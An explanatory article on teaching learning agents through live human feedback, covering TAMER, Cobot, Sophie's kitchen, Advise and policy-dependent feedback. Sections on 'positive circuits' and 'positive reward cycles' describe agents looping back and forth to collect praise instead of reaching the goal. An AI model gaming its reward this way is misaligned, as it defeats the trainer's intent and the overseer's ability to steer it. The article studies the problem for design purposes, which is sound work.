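# Real-Time Human Correction and Interactive Shaping of Learning Agents

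## What is real-time correction of a learning agent?

Real-time correction is a way of teaching an agent, which is a program or robot that chooses actions and changes its behaviour with experience. A person, called the overseer, watches the agent and signals while it is still acting that its behaviour should change. The overseer can press a button to mark an action as good or bad, take the controls for a few seconds, or push a robot arm onto another path, none of which requires a shared language.

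Much of the interest in such methods comes from the difficulty of learning alone. An agent that starts from nothing often needs hundreds to hundreds of thousands of attempts to perform a task acceptably, and some attempts are expensive. *Design Principles for Creating Human-Shapable Agents* (Knox, Fasel and Stone, 2009) gives the example of a robotic car, which cannot take a thousand tries at learning to drive on mountain roads. Faster computers do not help much, because a robot that acts ten times a second still needs about a quarter of an hour to collect ten thousand samples of its own behaviour. A person who knows something about the task may be able to spare the agent many of those attempts.

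### Situations, actions and values

The field takes its vocabulary from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards. At each step of a task, the agent is in some situation, called the state, *s*, and chooses an action, *a*, after which the state changes. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021), in *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, illustrate this with the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge. The state is the picture on the screen, or the last few pictures, and the actions are the moves available to the player's character. The agent's policy, π, is its rule for choosing actions, and π(a|s) is the probability that it takes action *a* in state *s*.

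The task reward is a score that comes from the task itself, such as the points in the game. Points in Montezuma's Revenge are very rare, so an agent that looked only one step ahead would almost never have a reason to prefer one move to another. Reinforcement learning therefore counts future reward too, usually at a reduced rate. A discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets the reduction, and the total that the agent tries to make large is

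r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where r₀ is the reward for the present step, r₁ the reward for the next, and so on. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives three steps from now counts as 0.9³ × 10, or 7.29.

Three further quantities follow from this sum. The state value V(s) is the total an agent can expect on average if it starts in state *s* and follows its policy from there. The action value Q(s, a) is the expected total if the agent first takes action *a*, whatever its policy would have chosen, and follows the policy afterwards:

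Q(s, a) = expected value of [r + γV(s′)]

where r is the immediate reward and s′ the state that comes next. The advantage is the difference between the two:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

The advantage of an action is how much better it is than what the agent's current policy would achieve on average in the same situation. It is positive when the action is better than that average and negative when it is worse.

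For example, suppose a delivery robot stands at a junction of three corridors, and the task ends when it reaches the far end of whichever one it takes. The left corridor is worth 2, the middle one 5 and the right one 8. These are the action values, and neither the robot nor its overseer can see them. If the robot picks a corridor at random, the state value is the average, 5, and the advantages are −3, 0 and +3. If the robot improves until it takes the right corridor eight times in ten and each of the others once in ten, the state value rises to 7.1 and the advantages become −5.1, −2.1 and +0.9. The middle corridor is still worth 5, but its advantage is now negative because the robot usually does better.

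### Three channels

The simplest channel is scalar feedback. A person, called the trainer, gives the agent a single number, such as +1 or −1, to judge what it has just done. When the robot at the junction rolls down the middle corridor, the trainer presses a button to judge that choice. The robot learns nothing directly about the other two corridors, and it has to work out which of its recent actions the press referred to, a problem known as credit assignment. It also has to assume something about what the number measures. Two well-known algorithms make different assumptions. TAMER learns to predict the trainer's signal and picks the action with the highest prediction, while COACH treats the signal as an advantage.

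In a takeover, the overseer temporarily takes control of the robot. Suppose the robot turns towards the left corridor and the overseer grabs the joystick, steers the robot into the right-hand one and lets go. The robot now has a record of when the overseer stepped in, which suggests that something about its course had become unacceptable. The record also includes the actions the overseer chose instead and the point at which the overseer was content to let the robot carry on alone. A takeover gives the robot much more information than a button press, but it requires more skill from the overseer, who has to be able to drive the robot.

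A nudge is a partial correction. For example, the overseer pushes a rolling robot to the right, or presses down on a robot arm that is carrying a cup too high, and the agent continues its own motion from the new position. The agent learns from the push which way to adjust, but not how far to go or whether the overseer cares about the path, the destination or an obstacle in between.

These signals work without a common vocabulary because each reaches the agent in a form it can already register. A button press becomes a number, and Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, allow any signal that a machine can convert into a number, including a spoken "yes" or "no". A takeover arrives as movements of the agent's own controls, and a push as a force on its body or a change in its position. Designers still have to decide what the signal implies about the behaviour,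 which is most of the difficulty.

Spoken advice differs because it states a rule, an action to take when some condition holds, and the agent has to understand the rule before using it. This was a serious obstacle in 2009, and many advice-taking systems required people to write their advice in a scripting or programming language. Language models have since removed much of that obstacle. A second problem, raised by Knox and Stone, remains because a person may see that an agent has done badly without being able to tell why.

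Demonstrations given beforehand show the agent a complete performance by someone else, so they cover the situations the demonstrator met, which may not be the ones the agent's own mistakes lead it into. In comparisons of recorded behaviour, a person watches two stretches of what the agent itself did and picks the better one. This judgement is made afterwards and applies to a whole stretch, whereas live feedback, as Zhang and colleagues define it, applies to a particular decision in a particular state.

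### From animal training to software

Teaching by well-timed signals is older than learning machines. The psychologist B. F. Skinner spent the 1930s studying how rewards change behaviour in rats, but an apparatus delivered the rewards. According to *A day of great illumination* (Peterson, 2004), Skinner first shaped a response by hand in 1943, on the top floor of a flour mill in Minneapolis. He, Keller Breland and Norman Guttman taught a pigeon to swat a small wooden ball towards toy pins with its beak. Skinner later wrote that the result "amazed us" and that Breland was impressed enough to leave academic psychology and train animals commercially (*Cumulative Record*, reproduced by the B. F. Skinner Foundation, 2022).

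In shaping, a trainer rewards successive approximations to the wanted behaviour. Skinner described the method in a 1951 magazine article. According to Peterson's *The World's First Look at Shaping* (2001), that article was the first in print to use the word "shaping" and the first to describe training with a clicker. To teach a dog to hold its head high, the trainer sights a horizontal line on the opposite wall and rewards the dog whenever its head happens to rise above it. Once the dog does this often, the trainer picks a slightly higher line and stops rewarding anything below it. Food takes a moment to deliver, and by then the dog is doing something else. The trainer therefore first pairs a click with food until the click itself works as a reward, and can then use it to mark the exact instant of the right movement.

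A reporter from *LOOK* magazine doubted that it was so easy, so he brought Skinner a young Dalmatian called Agnes and asked him to teach her to run up a wall. Skinner first paired each flash of the photographer's light with a cube of beef, then used the flash in place of a clicker. He taped stripes to the wall to gauge the height of her jumps. The training took twenty minutes. Peterson credits some of this to luck, since Dalmatians are keen jumpers and the stripes probably gave Agnes something to aim at. Still, the procedure has the main features of scalar feedback to a machine. The signal is simple, its timing matters a great deal, and the trainer raises the standard as the learner improves, so a jump that earned a flash in the first minute is no longer enough by the tenth.

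Roboticists took up the idea in the 1990s. *Shaping robot behavior using principles from instrumental conditioning* (1997) presented a computational model of shaping that edited a robot's built-in action sequences in response to timed rewards. A mobile robot learned several tasks with it. Yoon, Burke and colleagues (2000), in *Interactive Training for Synthetic Characters*, built clicker training into the software behind an animated creature. Kaplan, Oudeyer and colleagues (2002), in *Robotic clicker training*, used the method to train an enhanced version of AIBO, Sony's four-legged robot. Blumberg and colleagues (2002), in *Integrated learning for interactive synthetic characters*, drew on animal training to teach a simulated dog, which could learn sequences of several actions and link them to spoken cues.

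A patent on clicker training for robots, which the European Patent Office published as *Autonomous robot* (2006), shows how closely the technique follows animal training. To teach a robot to dig, the trainer breaks the task into smaller responses that the robot can already manage, sitting and then a greeting gesture, and leads the robot through them with repeated secondary signals, the equivalent of the click. The trainer gives the primary signal, the equivalent of food, only when the robot digs, and this signal establishes the behaviour. The robot dogs provide limited evidence about learning. Knox and Stone pointed out that neither of the two 2002 projects measured performance against an explicit standard, and that it was unclear whether the methods would work beyond teaching tricks.

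Cobot was a more revealing case because it learned from many people who were there for their own reasons. It was a program that ran in LambdaMOO, a text-based online world founded in 1990, and it spent most of its time in a busy virtual living room. In *Cobot*, Isbell, Shelton and colleagues (2001) gave it nine actions, from which it chose one every few minutes without being prompted. It could stay silent, raise one of four kinds of topic, start one of two kinds of word game called a roll call, comment on the mood of the room, or introduce two users to each other. Anyone present could type a command to reward or punish it, and Cobot applied any feedback that arrived before its next action to its last one. It also counted gestures that users already made to one another, such as a hug or a spank, as weaker rewards or punishments. Cobot learned a separate policy for each user and mixed the policies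 of those in the room, so that one enthusiastic user could not determine how it behaved toward everyone.

Between May and October 2000, Cobot took 63,123 such actions and received 3,171 rewards and punishments from 254 users, about one for every twenty actions. Most users lost interest quickly, and 218 gave feedback twenty times or fewer. The learned policy stayed close to random choice for all but a few devoted trainers. One of these, whom the paper calls User M, gave feedback 594 times and clearly loved roll calls. Cobot's policy for User M came to choose roll calls with probability 0.99, and its behaviour shifted accordingly when User M entered the room.

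Yet Cobot's average reward fell over the five months, which would be a sign of failure in ordinary reinforcement learning. Isbell and colleagues gave two other explanations. People's tastes drifted, and a joke that was fresh in May later became irritating. Satisfied users, including User M, also stopped giving feedback because they saw no need to keep praising a program that already did what they wanted. Unlike a task reward, a human trainer's feedback for the same achievement changes over time, so an agent that treats the two alike will misread a contented person's silence as a loss.

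This distinction is reflected in two meanings of "shaping". In reinforcement learning, the word more often means adding an extra signal to a task reward to speed up learning. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) reviews such methods and the guarantee behind the classical version. If every state has a fixed score Φ(s), and the extra reward for moving from *s* to *s′* is γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), then the policies that were best before the addition remain best after it, because whatever the agent gains by entering a promising state it gives back on leaving. A person who gives rewards by pressing a button need not follow this formula. Knox and Stone used "shaping" in Skinner's sense and removed the task reward, so that the trainer alone determined what counted as good behaviour.

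### The overseer's judgement

Scalar feedback requires little of the trainer, who in Knox and Stone's account only has to observe the agent, judge its behaviour and send a signal. Trainers can therefore teach tasks they could not perform themselves, such as flying a simulated helicopter or controlling a robot with too many joints for a joystick. Zhang and colleagues compare the trainer to a sports coach, who cannot match the athlete but can often give useful feedback. They suggest that guidance may even improve a learner's performance more than a demonstration would.

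However, judging can itself be hard. Knox and colleagues imagine a trainer who punishes a checkers move that loses no piece, because the trainer can see that it will lead to trouble later. That signal is valuable only if the trainer has read the position correctly. Knox and Stone accordingly expected the information a teacher provides to limit the agent's performance.

The same holds for the other channels. Suppose the overseer at the junction wrongly believes the middle corridor is best. When the robot takes the right-hand corridor, she will press −1, steer it back with the joystick, or shove it to the left. A robot that learns faithfully from any of these corrections will settle for 5 when it had already found 8. Such errors may matter little with a beginner robot, since most of its choices are bad in ways anyone can see. As the agent improves, the obvious mistakes disappear, leaving the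 choices the overseer is least able to assess. It is hard to say how useful a correction still is when the person giving it can no longer reliably tell whether the behaviour was good.

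## How does an agent learn from a stream of "good" and "bad" signals?

In TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), an agent learns a task only from a trainer's button presses. Knox and Stone (2008) introduced the method with the computer game Tetris. A year later, they extended it to tasks that move too fast for a person to judge one action at a time.

### Modelling the trainer

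The method assumes that the trainer's judgements follow some function H(s, a), the feedback the trainer would give for action *a* in situation *s*. The agent cannot see this function, so it estimates it as Ĥ(s, a) using supervised learning, in which a program learns from labelled examples to predict the labels of new ones. Each action the agent has taken is an example, and the trainer's feedback is its label.

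In the basic version the agent repeats this loop at every time step:

1. Read the feedback, *h*, that has arrived since the previous step.
2. If *h* is not zero, subtract the model's prediction for the last action from *h* and adjust the model to shrink that error.
3. Observe the current situation and predict the feedback for every available action.
4. Take the action with the highest prediction and wait for the next step.

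In Tetris, pieces made of four blocks fall into a grid, and the player clears a line by filling a whole row. The agent chose where each piece would land. It described the board by 22 features, including the height of each column and the number of holes (empty cells with a block somewhere above them), and it described a placement by how much each feature would change. The predicted feedback is a weighted sum of those changes,

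Ĥ(s, a) = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + w₃f₃ + …

and each press moves every weight a little:

wᵢ ← wᵢ + α × (h − Ĥ(s, a)) × fᵢ

where α, the step size, sets how fast the model changes. Suppose all the weights are zero, α is 0.1, and the agent drops a piece that creates two new holes. The trainer presses −1. The error is −1, so the weight on holes falls to 0.1 × (−1) × 2, or −0.2. From then on, each new hole lowers a placement's predicted feedback by 0.2, even on boards the trainer has never commented on. This kind of generalisation lets a few hundred presses cover a game with an enormous number of possible boards.

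The agent skips the update when *h* is zero because silence is ambiguous. The trainer may have looked away or, like Cobot's contented users, may have stopped giving feedback because the agent already does what they want. In either case, a TAMER agent keeps its current policy. It can also go on acting after the trainer leaves, since its model still predicts how the trainer would have judged its actions.

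Knox and Stone expected trainers to raise their standards as the agent improved, so they recommended models that learn continuously and give more weight to recent feedback. The model's numbers can differ from the trainer's as long as both rank the actions in the same order. However, Ĥ takes only the situation and the action as inputs, and evidence suggests that people's feedback also depends on how the agent has been behaving. The linear formula is easier to replace, and *Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) used a deep neural network instead.

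### Why the agent does not look ahead

TAMER sets the discount factor γ to 0, so the agent considers only the feedback it expects for its next action. This works because a trainer's feedback can already account for later consequences, as when a trainer punishes a checkers move for the trouble it will cause later. It would be a poor choice with a task reward as rare as the points in Montezuma's Revenge. With γ at 0, the action value Q(s, a) equals the expected feedback for that action, so the agent's model of the trainer also gives it the action values.

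Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, later tested whether looking further ahead would help. People trained a simulated robot to reach a goal 19 moves away on a grid of 30 squares. The experiment varied the discount factor γ, which sets how much weight the robot gives to future reward. The robot performed best when γ was low, and its performance fell steeply as γ approached 1.

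This happened because people praise more than they punish. Suppose a trainer gives +1 for every step towards the goal and −0.5 for every step back. With γ = 0.99, walking straight to the goal earns a discounted total of about 17.4, because the episode ends there. Stepping forward and back forever earns about 25.4, so an agent that maximises this total never reaches the goal. An agent with γ = 0 considers only the immediate reward, so it chooses +1 over −0.5 at each square and keeps walking towards the goal. Knox and Stone called loops with a net positive reward "positive circuits" and found that 86.6% of the trainers had created at least one. *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)* (2025) still treats the bias towards positive feedback as a problem for robots trained with TAMER.

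The researchers then removed the ending, so that when the robot reached the goal, it went back to the start and the task continued. In the example above, walking to the goal repeatedly is now worth 100, well above the value of the loop. Trainers taught this version of the task successfully even with γ at 0.99, which Knox and Stone reported as the first success of its kind. The far-sighted agents could also learn where the goal was, so they could cope better when the usual route no longer worked. A TAMER agent learns only which move to make in each square, so the trainer has to manage its behaviour move by move.

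Language model training from human feedback now usually uses the other extreme. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), virtually all implementations set the discount factor γ to 1, because the score applies to the complete response, not to individual words.

### Why greedy choice still explores

In ordinary reinforcement learning, designers often add some random actions so that the agent doesn't get stuck on its first guess by always taking the action with the highest prediction. Knox and Stone found that TAMER rarely needed them, because the trainer's disapproval leads the agent to try something new.

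The delivery robot at the junction of three corridors begins with a prediction of 0 for each corridor and picks the left one, which is worth 2. The trainer presses −1, and with a step size of 0.2 the prediction for the left corridor drops to −0.2. The predictions for the other two are now higher, so the robot tries the middle one. The trainer presses −1 again, which lowers that prediction to −0.2 too, so the robot takes the right corridor on its third attempt. The trainer presses +1, and the robot keeps choosing that corridor.

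This depends on the trainer knowing that the right-hand corridor exists and is better. If she thinks the middle one is good enough and presses +1, the prediction for that corridor rises to 0.2 and the robot never tries the right-hand one. Knox and Stone acknowledged that the agent needs another way to explore when the trainer does not know about an action or its value.

### Which action was the press about?

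Tetris agents made less than one decision per second, which gave the trainer time to judge each placement. Many tasks require faster decisions, and an agent that acts every 150 milliseconds will have taken several more actions by the time a person notices a mistake and presses a button. TAMER therefore divides the credit for each press among recent steps, according to how likely each was to be the one the trainer meant to judge.

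To do so it needs an estimate of how long people take to respond. Let f(x) be the probability density of a delay of *x* seconds between an action and the feedback for it. If a step began tᵢ seconds before the press and ended tᵢ₋₁ seconds before it, the weight of that step is the probability that the delay fell between the two:

cᵢ = ∫ f(x) dx, from tᵢ₋₁ to tᵢ

The steps' weights add up to 1. In their experiment with 150-millisecond steps, Knox and Stone treated every delay between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds as equally likely and ruled out anything shorter or longer. They based the lower limit on studies of human response times. If the press arrives just as a new step begins, the weights are as follows:

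| Step (milliseconds before the press) | Overlap with the 200–600 ms range | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0–150 | none | 0 |
| 150–300 | 100 ms | 100/400 = 0.25 |
| 300–450 | 150 ms | 150/400 = 0.375 |
| 450–600 | 150 ms | 150/400 = 0.375 |

The most recent step gets no credit, since nobody could have reacted to it yet. The agent then combines the features of the other three steps in these proportions and makes one update. Suppose the model predicted feedback of 0.2, 0.4 and −0.2 for them, from the latest to the earliest. The blended prediction is 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.375 × 0.4 + 0.375 × (−0.2), or 0.125. If the trainer pressed +1, the error is 0.875, and the agent adjusts its weights to reduce it.

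The rule assumes that each press refers to a single step. Knox and Stone acknowledged that this would sometimes be wrong, for instance when the trainer is reacting to a whole manoeuvre, but they expected little harm because the credit is spread over neighbouring steps. In a later version, they instead gave each step one label, the sum of its shares of all the presses that might refer to it. A +1 then adds 0.25, 0.375 and 0.375 to the labels of the three steps, and a second press soon afterwards adds its own shares.

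The exact length of the window may not matter much. *Feedback Manipulation Regularization* (2026), which adds feedback to learning from demonstrations, compared windows of 300, 600 and 1,000 milliseconds on one task. Mean success was 0.688, 0.708 and 0.758 respectively, but with only five training runs per setting and standard deviations of about 0.45, the differences could easily be due to chance.

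### Tetris and Mountain Car

Nine people trained agents to play Tetris. Five knew artificial intelligence well, and four had no background in computer science. They watched the game and pressed one key for good and another for bad. The experimenters told them nothing about the features or how the agent learned. Each person practised for two runs, and only the third counted. According to the instructions Knox and Stone published, practice would take about ten minutes and the real session about fifteen.

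The agents cleared a mean of 65.89 lines per game by their third game. Knox and Stone compared this with published results for programs that learned from the game's own score.

| Method | Mean lines at game 3 | Best mean | Games needed for best |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAMER | 65.89 | 65.89 | 3 |
| Relational reinforcement learning (RRL-KBR) | 5 | 50 | 120 |
| Genetic algorithm | about 0 | 586,103 | 3,000 |
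| Cross-entropy policy search (CE+RL) | about 0 | 348,895 | 5,000 |

The last two methods are forms of policy search, which tries complete policies and keeps variations of those that score well. They learned nothing in their first hundred games or more but later played thousands of times better than any TAMER agent. TAMER's advantage was therefore in the early games, and such an advantage is valuable for a robot that wears out or breaks things while it practises. The comparison also somewhat favours TAMER, because the three-game count excludes the two practice runs in which the trainers learned to teach.

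Most trainers stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game, saying they did not think they could train the agent to play any better. The amount of feedback rose until the third game and then dropped sharply, although the games stayed about as long. The learner may have been at fault, rather than the trainers' judgement. Some of the far stronger programs used the same kind of linear formula. Knox and Stone suspected that small updates with a constant step size could not tune the formula finely enough, or that such a formula could describe an excellent policy but not accurately predict a person's feedback.

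Mountain Car tests the opposite conditions, with a simple task and fast decisions. A simulated car starts in a valley and lacks the power to drive straight up to the goal, so it has to rock back and forth to gain momentum. Every 150 milliseconds, the agent chooses to accelerate left, accelerate right or coast. The task reward is −1 per step, so a higher total means a quicker climb. The agent did not use this reward, but the trainers knew about it and had instructions to maximize the total.

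Nineteen people each trained three TAMER agents for twenty attempts, with the first agent serving as practice. Knox and Stone compared these agents with Sarsa, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that estimates action values from the task reward. They tuned one Sarsa agent to do well over three attempts and another to do well over twenty. On average, the TAMER agents beat the first Sarsa agent throughout. They beat the second for five attempts and were about equal to it after that, and their total over all twenty attempts was better. Agents with the five best trainers outperformed both Sarsa agents, while those with the five worst did somewhat worse than the Sarsa agent tuned for twenty attempts. Technical knowledge did not explain the gap between trainers, since the four without a computer science background did at least as well as the other fifteen.

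### Adding the task reward

Bahrpeyma classes TAMER as a replacement for the task reward, which is what a user wants for some purposes. But ignoring a reliable task reward wastes information. Knox and Stone (2010), in *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning*, described human feedback as rich but flawed, and task reward as poor but flawless. A person can judge every move, but gets bored, makes mistakes and often has low standards. Task reward is often rare, but it correctly defines success.

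They therefore had a person train a TAMER agent first, then used the resulting model, Ĥ, to help a Sarsa agent learn Mountain Car from the task reward. They compared eight ways of doing this over 500 attempts per run, with models from two of the nineteen earlier trainers, the best one and one of middling skill. The table compares each method with Sarsa alone, and β is a weight that shrinks by 2% after each attempt.

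| Method | How the trainer's model enters | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reward shaping | Adds βĤ(s, a) to the task reward | Better |
| Extra feature | Gives Sarsa Ĥ(s, a) as another input | Worse |
| Initial values | Starts Q as a multiple of Ĥ | No consistent gain |
| Q augmentation | Adds a fixed multiple of Ĥ to Q, both in choosing and in learning | Better |
| Extra action | Adds "do what TAMER would do" to the list of actions | Better with the best trainer, much worse with the middling one |
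| Action biasing | Adds βĤ to Q only when choosing an action | Best total reward |
| Control sharing | Lets TAMER choose the action with a probability that starts at 1 and shrinks | Second-best total reward |
| Potential-based shaping | Rewards moves into situations where Ĥ predicts higher feedback | Little effect |

With the middling trainer's model, the four methods marked as better or best also outperformed the TAMER agent itself in both total reward and final performance. With the best trainer's model, the TAMER agent performed so well from the start that only action biasing and control sharing earned more total reward.

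These two methods change which actions the agent takes but not the reward it learns from. Reward shaping, by contrast, adds the trainer's evaluation to the reward, so the agent's action values become estimates of a mixture of the two. Action biasing uses the evaluation only to steer the agent towards actions the trainer favours, and the agent then learns from the rewards those actions earn. If the trainer was wrong, the action values will eventually reflect that, and by then β will be small enough for those values to determine what the agent does.

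Potential-based shaping is guaranteed to leave the best policies unchanged, but it hardly helped. Knox and Stone thought this was because trainers mostly convey which action is better in a given situation, and little about which situations are better.

Sarsa on its own learned best when every action started with an optimistic value of 0, which is higher than the true value of any action in Mountain Car. Combined with a trainer's model, it did better with pessimistic starting values of about −120. When all values start too high, an action's value falls as soon as the agent tries it. The agent tries the trainer's recommended actions first, so their values soon fall below those of the actions she would have avoided.

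In *Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward*, Knox and Stone (2012) repeated the test with the four successful methods and added a second task, balancing a pole on a moving cart. Action biasing and control sharing again beat both Sarsa and TAMER on every measure. Reward shaping, the method researchers had most often proposed for using human feedback, made no significant difference on the pole task. It was also sensitive to β, so a designer who could not test many values beforehand might get worse results than with no trainer.

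All of this still required the trainer to finish before the agent began to learn from the task reward. To let a person step in at any time, Knox and Stone replaced the steadily shrinking β with one that depends on where the trainer has recently been active. The agent keeps a trace between 0 and 1 for each feature of the situation. A trace rises when the trainer is teaching while that feature is present, and decays when no teaching is going on. The weight on the trainer's model is then

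β = c × (e₁f₁ + e₂f₂ + …) / (f₁ + f₂ + …)

where the *e*'s are the traces, the *f*'s show how strongly each feature is present now, and *c* is a constant. In a situation whose features all have traces of 0.9, the trainer's model gets 90% of its maximum weight. Where the traces have faded to 0.05, it gets 5%, and the agent relies almost entirely on what it has learned from the task reward.

One of the researchers trained agents in this way, starting either at the first attempt or after 20 attempts in Mountain Car and 25 in pole balancing. Every combination did better than Sarsa alone, and even the weakest in pole balancing earned almost twice Sarsa's reward. There were only three runs per condition, too few to establish statistical significance. Knox and Stone hoped that late feedback would do little harm to an agent that was already performing optimally, but they did not test such an agent,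 since even in the late-start runs the policy still had obvious faults when the person began correcting it.

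## What do people mean by their feedback, and how should an agent read it?

A button press gives an agent a number without the reason behind it. TAMER assumes that the trainer is always judging the action the agent has just taken. But researchers who watched untrained people teach simulated agents found that people also press the button to encourage the agent or to suggest what it should do next. People can also praise or punish the same action depending on how well the agent was doing before.

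### Teaching a simulated robot to bake

Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, asked 18 people to train Sophie, a robot in a video-game kitchen, to bake a cake. The robot had to put flour and eggs in a bowl, stir them, move the batter to a tray and put the tray in the oven. The kitchen had about 10,000 possible situations, each with two to seven available actions. The robot used Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates action values from reward, and it treated the trainer's signals as reward. Trainers dragged the mouse up for a positive signal or down for a negative one, and could send any value between −1 and +1 at any moment. They could not tell the robot what to do. Seventeen of the 18 trainers taught it the task.

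Trainers could also click on an object while sending a message to show what the message was about. The instructions described these messages as feedback, so they should have been about the object the robot had just used. For eight of the 18 trainers, fewer than half were. Fifteen trainers sent rewards to the bowl or the tray while it sat empty on the shelf in front of the robot, when the robot had done nothing with it to deserve praise. Thomaz and colleagues concluded that these trainers were trying to get the robot to pick it up. The algorithm could not use such hints because it did not take into account which object the trainer had clicked on. Many trainers noticed that the clicks made no difference and stopped using them.

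In a second paper, *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz and Breazeal (2006) changed the robot so that trainers could guide its next action. In another study with human trainers, the robot's learning improved significantly on several measures.

On average, 69.8% of the rewards in the kitchen were positive. The robot's progress does not fully explain this, because most trainers already favoured positive rewards in the first quarter of training, long before the robot was behaving correctly. Thomaz and colleagues suggested that people may feel a learner needs encouragement, and several trainers said they thought the robot would learn better from praise. Trainers may also have given up on punishment because a Q-learning agent often shows no immediate reaction to a negative signal, which can make the signal seem useless. Thomaz and Breazeal later gave trainers a separate button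 for encouragement, and people then used the main signal less for that purpose.

The trainers averaged 0.77 rewards per action, and their rate rose over the first three quarters of training, whereas the rate fell among Cobot's users and the Tetris trainers. In interviews, the kitchen trainers said they gave more feedback because they had come to realise it was helping, even when the robot did not respond at once. The rate of feedback therefore depends partly on what the trainer believes about the learner, so an agent cannot safely take a falling rate as a sign that it is doing well or badly.

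### Positive reward cycles

Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) give one interpretation of such behaviour in the title of their article, *People teach with rewards and punishments as communication, not reinforcements*. On this view, a press is a message such as "that was good" rather than a reward that the agent should try to collect as often as possible.

The distinction matters because an agent can keep collecting reward by repeating a loop of moves, as it did in Knox and Stone's "positive circuits". Their trainers created these by praising more than they punished, but the same problem can arise even when a trainer judges every move correctly. Suppose an agent is nine moves from a goal, where the episode ends, and the trainer gives +1 for every move along the right route and nothing for any other move. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, walking straight to the goal is worth about 8.6, while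 stepping forward and back forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.99²), or about 50.

Wang (2020), in *Interactive Reinforcement Learning from Human Language and Evaluative Feedback Through Task Decomposition*, calls this pattern a positive reward cycle. The trainer praised only correct moves, but the agent undoes its progress so that it can make the same correct move and be praised again.

She could prevent this by punishing each step back at least as strongly as she praises each step forward. But then she would have to check her feedback for loopholes, as a programmer checks a reward function. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) object in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* that this restricts how people can teach. They wanted an algorithm that could learn from the feedback people naturally give, so they first tested what that feedback depends on.

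### The same step after different behaviour

MacGlashan and colleagues recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to train a virtual dog. The dog had to reach a yellow square on a small grid as fast as possible without crossing two green ones. The experimenters told each trainer that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task and showed examples of each. A bad dog walked straight through the green squares, an alright dog avoided them but took a detour that began with a step to the left, and a good dog took the shortest route around them.

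After every step, the trainer moved a slider between −50 and +50. Its labels ranged from a mild electric shock and scolding to praise and treats, with "do nothing" at zero. Each trainer watched the dog make three trips. On the first two, the dog behaved as the trainer had been led to expect. On the third, every dog took the alright route, whatever feedback it had received. The researchers compared the feedback for the first step of that third trip, which was the same action in the same place for every trainer.

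| Behaviour on the first two trips | Mean feedback | Median | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad, so the dog was improving | +9.8 | +24.0 | 22.2 |
| Alright, so the dog was steady | −18.3 | −23.5 | 24.6 |
| Good, so the dog was getting worse | −10.8 | −18.0 | 20.7 |

People who had seen the dog behave badly tended to reward the step, while everyone else tended to punish it. The improving group differed from each of the others at p < 0.01, while the steady and worsening groups did not differ significantly from each other. This is policy-dependent feedback, meaning that its sign or size for the same action depends on how the agent has been behaving. Earlier observations that trainers give less feedback over time had also suggested that feedback depends on the policy, but those trainers might have been tired. Tiredness cannot explain why one group rewarded a step that the others punished.

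The advantage of the step accounts for part of this pattern. The detour has a positive advantage for a dog that used to run through the green squares, because it is an improvement, and a negative advantage for a dog that used to take the shortest route. But trainers gave the lowest mean score to steady dogs, which did exactly what they always do and so had an advantage of zero. Wang suggests that a trainer who sees no improvement for a long time may become disappointed and begin to punish behaviour that used to be acceptable. The trainers of steady dogs had some reason to be disappointed, since their feedback on two trips had changed nothing.

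The result for the improving group is also weaker than the median suggests. The mean is much lower than the median, so some trainers must have punished the step heavily. The test of whether feedback was above zero reached p < 0.05 only in its one-sided form, and MacGlashan and colleagues did not report group sizes. The study gives good evidence that past behaviour affects feedback, but less evidence that people's feedback values follow the advantage formula.

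### Rival readings of a press

An algorithm designer must decide how to interpret the trainer's numeric feedback. Q-learning treats it as reward and adds up what the agent will collect over time, so the agent can get stuck in reward cycles. TAMER treats it as a sample of the action's value, judged against the behaviour the trainer wants. Zhang and colleagues call this a policy-independent model because the right label for an action stays the same as the agent's behaviour changes.

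Another approach is to treat feedback as evidence about which action is right. Griffith and colleagues (2013) did this in *Policy Shaping* with an algorithm called Advise. According to *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019), Advise interprets each press as a label, "right" or "wrong", and assumes that the trainer labels correctly with probability C. If an action has received Δ more "right" labels than "wrong" ones, and the agent began with no opinion, Bayes' rule gives

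probability that the action is right = C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

With C = 0.8, an action that has received three "right" labels and one "wrong" one is right with probability 0.64/(0.64 + 0.04), or 94%. Another "right" label would raise this to about 98%. The labels affect only the agent's belief about what to do, so they don't add up to a reward that it could exploit. The agent can learn from a task reward at the same time. *Newtonian Action Advice* (2018) describes how Advise adds the trainer's labels to Bayesian Q-learning, in which the agent tracks its uncertainty about each action value. Advise outperformed other methods with simulated feedback, and later researchers confirmed that it works with human trainers.

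*Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback* (Loftin et al., 2015) extended this idea to silence with an algorithm called SABL (Strategy-Aware Bayesian Learning). SABL models how often a trainer explicitly praises and punishes, and the agent can learn these rates during training. Suppose a trainer stays silent after 80% of right actions, because she seldom praises, but after only 20% of wrong ones. If the agent initially thought an action was equally likely to be right or wrong, her silence raises the probability that it was right to 0.8/(0.8 + 0.2), or 80%. With a trainer who praises often and rarely punishes, the same silence would suggest a mistake.

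Advise and SABL both assume that the right label for an action stays the same throughout training. A trainer who raises her standards breaks that assumption. Suppose she labels the middle corridor "right" ten times while the delivery robot is a beginner, then labels it "wrong" three times after the robot discovers the right-hand corridor. With C = 0.8, Δ is 7, and Advise still gives a probability above 99.9% that the middle corridor is right. She would need to label it "wrong" seven more times to bring that probability down to 50%.
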